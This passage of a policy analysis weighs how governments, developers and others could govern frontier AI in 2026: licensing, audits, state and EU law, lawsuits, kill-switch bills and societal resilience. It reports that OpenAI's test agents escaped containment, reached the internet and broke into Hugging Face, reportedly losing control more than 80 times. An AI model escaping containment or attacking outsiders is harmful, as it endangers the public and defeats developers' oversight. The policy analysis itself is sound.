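No law requires an American developer to have a licence, meaning the government's permission, before releasing a model, and the order rules out reading section 3 as requiring one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's actions together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. The government has blocked one company's models, asked another to hold back its release and then given it a "green light", and said little about how it decides. Adam Conner of the Center also made this argument in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so the two articles represent one view.

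For the few American companies with the most capable closed models, the process now works much like licensing. One objection is that two cases are too few to establish a system. In June, Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy at Monument Advocacy, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*) that the action against Anthropic might prove a one-off. That was a fair reading at the time, but the government has since cleared GPT-5.6, and Kessler has told Congress that BIS can act against companies that don't cooperate. The process doesn't work like licensing for developers of open models, and a refusal to take part might still go unpunished, since no developer is publicly known to have refused.

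### The case for a fast power, and its dangers

A government that can only advise depends on the developer to stop a dangerous release. The developer loses money by stopping and may misjudge the danger, as OpenAI did when it resumed the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Officials may also know about an attack from intelligence they can't share. Passing a new law or holding a full hearing would take too long if criminals were already using a model against hospitals.

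Anthropic accepts in principle that the government should be able to block a model. Days before the June order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should have this power if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. The company objected to the lack of a clear, fair process based on technical facts. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, since every safeguard in use has such weaknesses.

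A government power to restrict models is less useful, even for safety, if its criteria are secret. A developer that doesn't know which findings will get its model withdrawn can't fix those problems in advance. It may also become reluctant to share bad test results with CAISI if they could lead to a shutdown, which would leave agencies knowing less about the models they most need to understand.

When officials choose the trusted partners in private, there is a risk of favouritism, whether or not it happened in June. They could give early access to a political ally or delay a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested, as the Center for American Progress warns. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber ability. There may be a good reason for treating Anthropic differently, but outsiders can't judge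 it without seeing the evidence.

The Atlantic Council proposes keeping the government's power to restrict models but limiting it. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria. Its Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model already in public use only after a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be responsible for the technical assessment. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, companies could appeal, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

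Some of these limits would have helped in June, but a 30-day expiry would have changed nothing because Anthropic was without Fable 5 for only 19 days. The written finding would have helped most, because Anthropic could have answered it with its tests of the eight other models. Requiring officials to show that harm is already under way seems too strict, because they couldn't act on strong evidence that an attack is about to begin. A better rule would allow an order for perhaps 72 hours on credible evidence of imminent harm, and require the full finding for anything longer.

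Public criteria also need a way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two, however easy it was to use. Independent testers would have to do the scoring, because developers would gain from low scores and a competitor that reported a flaw might gain from high ones.

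Officials should also have powers between a request and a worldwide ban. For instance, they could have required Anthropic to block security work on Fable 5 while the company trained the new classifier, leaving the rest of the service running. The export-control letter was a poor tool for that because it restricted access by nationality instead of by type of request, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

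### What allies and foreign users can rely on

Foreign customers have no assurance that the United States will not cut off a model again. Lutnick made no general exception for allies in June, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners, some of which run essential services. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the episode undermined the government's programme for selling American AI abroad. The White House defended the restrictions as balancing innovation and national security.

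Allied governments are in a similar position. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but only with Anthropic's cooperation. The June restriction covered every foreign person, so on its face British officials would have needed an American licence to continue. It is unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners under the new framework. When Axios asked for its article *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

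As a result, Froman writes, other countries can build either on American models that they might lose at any time or on domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are somewhat weaker and bring other risks. AISI's estimate gives a rough idea of the gap in cybersecurity, where it found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. A foreign hospital or power company can use both, with an American model for daily work and a tested open-weight model ready as a fallback.

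Allied governments can keep testing open models without anyone's permission, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. For closed models, they need firmer commitments from the US government, such as a written exemption for their official testers and a promise of notice before essential services lose access. Until the framework is public, they can't tell whether it already contains either commitment.

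## Dividing responsibility between governments, developers and others

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and controls the servers that run it, so it can change a safeguard within hours. But it has little access to intelligence about planned attacks and can't arrest anyone. Governments have intelligence services, police and scientists with clearance to discuss weapons, but they learn most of what they know about a model from its developer.

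The U.S. AI Safety Institute also gives tasks to companies and people other than governments and developers. Cloud companies guard the machines that hold the weights, and should match their security to how dangerous the model is. Hosting sites and app stores can forbid misuse in their terms of service and watch for it. Outside evaluators can contradict a developer's claims, academics can devise better tests, and users can report flaws.

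Firms that build products on a model have information that its developer lacks. Suppose a firm uses Model K, the hypothetical coding model, in a tool for hospital technicians. The firm knows where each customer works and can notice when someone uses the tool on another hospital's network, while Model K's developer sees only an ordinary request to test a server.

Sharing a task can also mean that nobody does it properly. Anthropic's agents reached the internet during tests because of a misunderstanding between the company and the firm running the test environments. Some companies also have several roles. Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, and employs the researchers whose report preceded the government's order against Fable 5.

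### Who decides, who acts and who checks

The table gives one reasonable division of the work. It separates the checker from the decision-maker wherever possible.

| Task | Who should decide | Who carries it out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Government, after consulting developers and independent scientists | Developers, who turn the thresholds into tests | Legislators and the public, using published criteria |
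| Testing | Government sets a minimum; developers add to it | Developers, then outside and government testers | Testers with no stake in the release, who repeat the key tests |
| Securing weights | Government sets a security level for each threshold | Developers and cloud companies | Hired break-in teams and, for the strongest models, intelligence agencies |
| Vetting users | Developers, under published rules | Developers and firms that resell access | Auditors, and an appeals body for rejected applicants |
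| Approving release | Developers, unless a government issues a reasoned order | Developers | An auditor beforehand, a court afterwards |
| Responding | The developer's responder on call; government if the developer fails to act | Developers, cloud companies, hosting sites and downstream firms | A safety group outside the team that wants to restart |
| Investigating | A public body with a legal right to records and interviews | Its investigators, with help from the developer's engineers | Outside experts, who review the published findings |

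American developers now make most of these decisions themselves. The table gives government the job of setting thresholds because a company that sets its own can loosen them when a valuable model is close to crossing them. It leaves decisions about ordinary releases to developers because officials could not review every new version of every model. The row on investigation differs most from current practice. METR examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and within limits that OpenAI set.

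### Promises that companies publish

Under self-governance, a developer writes and publishes its own safety rules and judges whether it has followed them. It also pays for this work. Customers, investors and employees can punish the developer for breaking its rules, but only if they find out.

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the thresholds, but the state Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

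Holding developers to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to 200 hours of attacks on its safeguards and stops after 50 has plainly broken its framework, but one that commits only to "appropriate testing" can argue after the same 50 hours that it has complied. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A legal minimum would solve part of the problem, because developers could no longer use a vague framework to excuse weak testing.

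Outsiders rarely see whether a company has kept its promises, so SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the statute, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain managers and colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

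California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who comes across alarming logs may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and a contractor may have even less protection. EU whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors and suppliers' staff. They suit the industry better because outside firms run many of its tests.

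From January, New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, so the fine alone would not deter it from releasing a model early, though bad publicity or a court order might.

### Duties in law, checked by outsiders

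Lawmakers can instead set the duties themselves and have someone outside the company check that it meets them. Illinois comes closest to this among the American states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

An annual audit works better for procedures than for models. An auditor can check once a year whether two people really have to approve access to the weights. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual audit could come months after the public started using a model. New models therefore need their own tests before release.

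If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. As one remedy, developers could pay into a common fund that a public agency uses to hire and assign auditors. The agency can also license auditors and withdraw the licence of one that misses obvious failures. Neither remedy increases the number of experts, and many people qualified to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or hope to.

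The EU's AI Act relies more on a regulator. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure the models and their hardware. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

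The Commission can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it, using independent experts if needed. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times New York's maximum for a first violation. Downstream firms can also file complaints with the Commission, which may alert it to problems the developer has not reported.

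Developers pay to comply, while the public funds the regulator. After only four months, it is too early to judge how well the Commission will use its powers. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider puts on the EU market, so a model kept entirely for internal research may not be covered, even if its agents can attack outsiders. This weakness matters more after the incidents of 2026.

### Approval by a government

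Under an approval system, a developer can't release certain models until officials agree. Enforcement is simple for a hosted model, because releasing it without permission would itself be illegal. Taxpayers can fund the reviews, or developers can pay fees, as drug companies do in the United States.

Customers also suffer if officials delay or withdraw a model. *The Off Switch* (Burnside, 2026) describes organisations that had built their work around Fable 5 and lost access to it overnight. It advises businesses to list the tasks that depend on one model and confirm that another model can do them.

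An approval system can wrongly clear dangerous models or hold back safe ones. Officials may be too cautious because they will be blamed if a model they clear later causes a disaster, while few people notice the benefits lost when a safe model waits six months. They may also face political pressure to approve a model if its developer is an important employer or donor. If the process is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring political allies.

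Approval at release can also come too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a release permit would not have prevented it. Rules on containing models during training and testing would have been more useful.

The best arrangement seems to be a set of legal duties that apply from training onwards, with outside audits and a narrow government power to block a release temporarily. Self-governance is still necessary, because only the developer can make the hundreds of daily decisions about a model, but it should not be the only protection against bad decisions by the developer.

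### Lawsuits and consumer protection

Governments can also act after something goes wrong, using laws that don't mention AI. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

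The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older areas of law. It uses unfair competition law to allege that OpenAI misled people by promising strict control of its tests, and public nuisance law to allege that the tests endanger everyone who uses connected computers. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a judge could order OpenAI to remove the danger without waiting for another victim. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

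Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. The number alone is a poor measure of danger, since reading one forbidden file and attacking a hospital could each count as one incident. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the case.

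The suit fills a gap in SB 53, which defines a reportable incident so narrowly that many of those 80 events may not have qualified. The unfair competition law sets penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a court decides how to count violations. If it counted one for each of 100,000 misled customers, the total could reach $250 million.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate AI companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony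 from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs models. The FTC had announced no findings by early December.

Lawsuits don't require anyone to predict every danger in advance, but they work badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company stands to lose only $500 million on average. Even a perfectly run court system would give it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

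### Bills in Congress after the elections

The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In return, it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

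Obernolte and Trahan then turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, sets out its main provisions from the sponsors' summary:

- It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that officials could change.
- An under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and assess incident reports. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too.
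- Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- The very largest would also have to hire independent verifiers, which the under secretary would license.

OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That is some evidence that large companies consider them affordable, though an established company may also support them because it prefers one national rule to many state ones. In late August, the bill was still waiting for a committee vote, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). His addition would address the failure at OpenAI more directly than an audit of published frameworks would.

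Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

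According to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), the bill's term "loss-of-control scenario" covers a risky action that the developer did not intend. Read broadly, that could include many ordinary mistakes by agents. CISA would write the rules on which incidents count, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how CISA narrowed the term. Officials also can't use a shutdown power if they don't know there is anything to stop, and in June and early July, only OpenAI had seen the warning signs in its tests. A shutdown power also doesn't work on models whose weights have been stolen or published.

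The power that Amodei called for in June goes further, because it would let the government block a model before release if outside assessors find it unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein quotes him as also wanting "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A law that did this would have to define unacceptable risk, provide for assessors independent of both the developer and the White House, and let a court quickly review an order to block a model. The Center for American Progress would also allow an override by Congress.

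*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a similar proposal in September. The proposal would create a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block certain unsafe models, allow companies to challenge those decisions in federal court, and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and published no text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Bernie Sanders instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

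None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. As of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

New versions have better prospects since Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). But President Trump would have to sign it, and Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that he still opposed regulation in September. WilmerHale counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats, with a few races then uncalled. Overriding a veto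 takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so they would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Hearings and subpoenas don't require the president's signature and will probably come first.

A three-year freeze on state laws also looks less likely, given how House Democrats received the June draft. A federal minimum that states could exceed would protect the public better while Congress learns what works. Developers would face more paperwork, though the laws in California, New York and Illinois already share many definitions.

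### Scarce expertise, small developers and foreign rivals

Almost every proposal assumes that the government can hire people who understand frontier models. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how staff and leadership changes have affected CAISI's capacity and independence. It also expects them to ask how staffing and budget cuts have weakened CISA, which the AI Kill Switch Act would put in charge of deciding what the law covers. If officials gained new powers but no new staff, they would have to rely on the developer's account of its model. They could borrow engineers from AI companies, but should then keep them away from decisions about their former employers and those employers' competitors.

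Rules with fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A $2 million audit costs 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 20% for one with $10 million. This supports tiering rules by company size, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both do. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded new company with no customers could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and stay in the lightest tier. The protections a model needs should therefore depend on its capability, and small companies that can't afford them should get public subsidies or free government testing.

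Rivalry between countries limits what any national rule can achieve. If the United States makes its developers wait for a review, China's developers can use the time to catch up, and anyone can download the models they publish. This is a reason to keep reviews short and focused on the most dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker argument against running tests in contained environments, or against securing model weights, since stolen weights would erase the US lead.

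Governments also have some influence over foreign models once domestic companies offer them. WilmerHale expects Congress to look more closely at American firms that host Chinese open-weight models. Governments could require hosts to test these models and monitor their use, much like domestic developers, but such requirements would not reach people who run copies on their own computers.

### Whether to strengthen society's defences instead

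Some researchers think this debate focuses too much on the models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience reduces the damage an attack does, whichever model the attacker used. Hospitals with tested backups can refuse to pay a ransom, and companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

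The earlier figures for Model K show why this is appealing. Gangs carry out 18 successful attacks a year with existing tools and would carry out 60 if anyone could use the model without safeguards. Suppose better backups and faster repairs would stop half of all attacks, and the model's safeguards would stop 90% of the 42 extra ones.

| | Attacks while safeguards hold | Attacks after an equally capable open model appears |
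|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards only | 22 | 60 |
| Resilience only | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 11 | 30 |

Safeguards prevent more harm at first, but their benefit disappears once attackers can download an equally capable model. Resilience still helps after that, and it also reduces the attacks that were happening before Model K existed. If the next open model is only months away, spending on hospitals' defences may prevent more harm than spending on a slightly better classifier.

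The argument is weaker where defences take years to build or may never be good enough. A country cannot produce a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in advance, and the growing backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows that even software defenders may not use the time they get. In these cases, restricting a model is worthwhile provided someone uses the months gained to build defences.

Resilience also raises the question of who pays. According to the California complaint, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A levy on large developers would partly address this objection. If the levy were 0.5% of revenue, the developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay $200 million a year, enough to employ 1,000 engineers at $200,000 each to repair the software that hospitals and water companies depend on.
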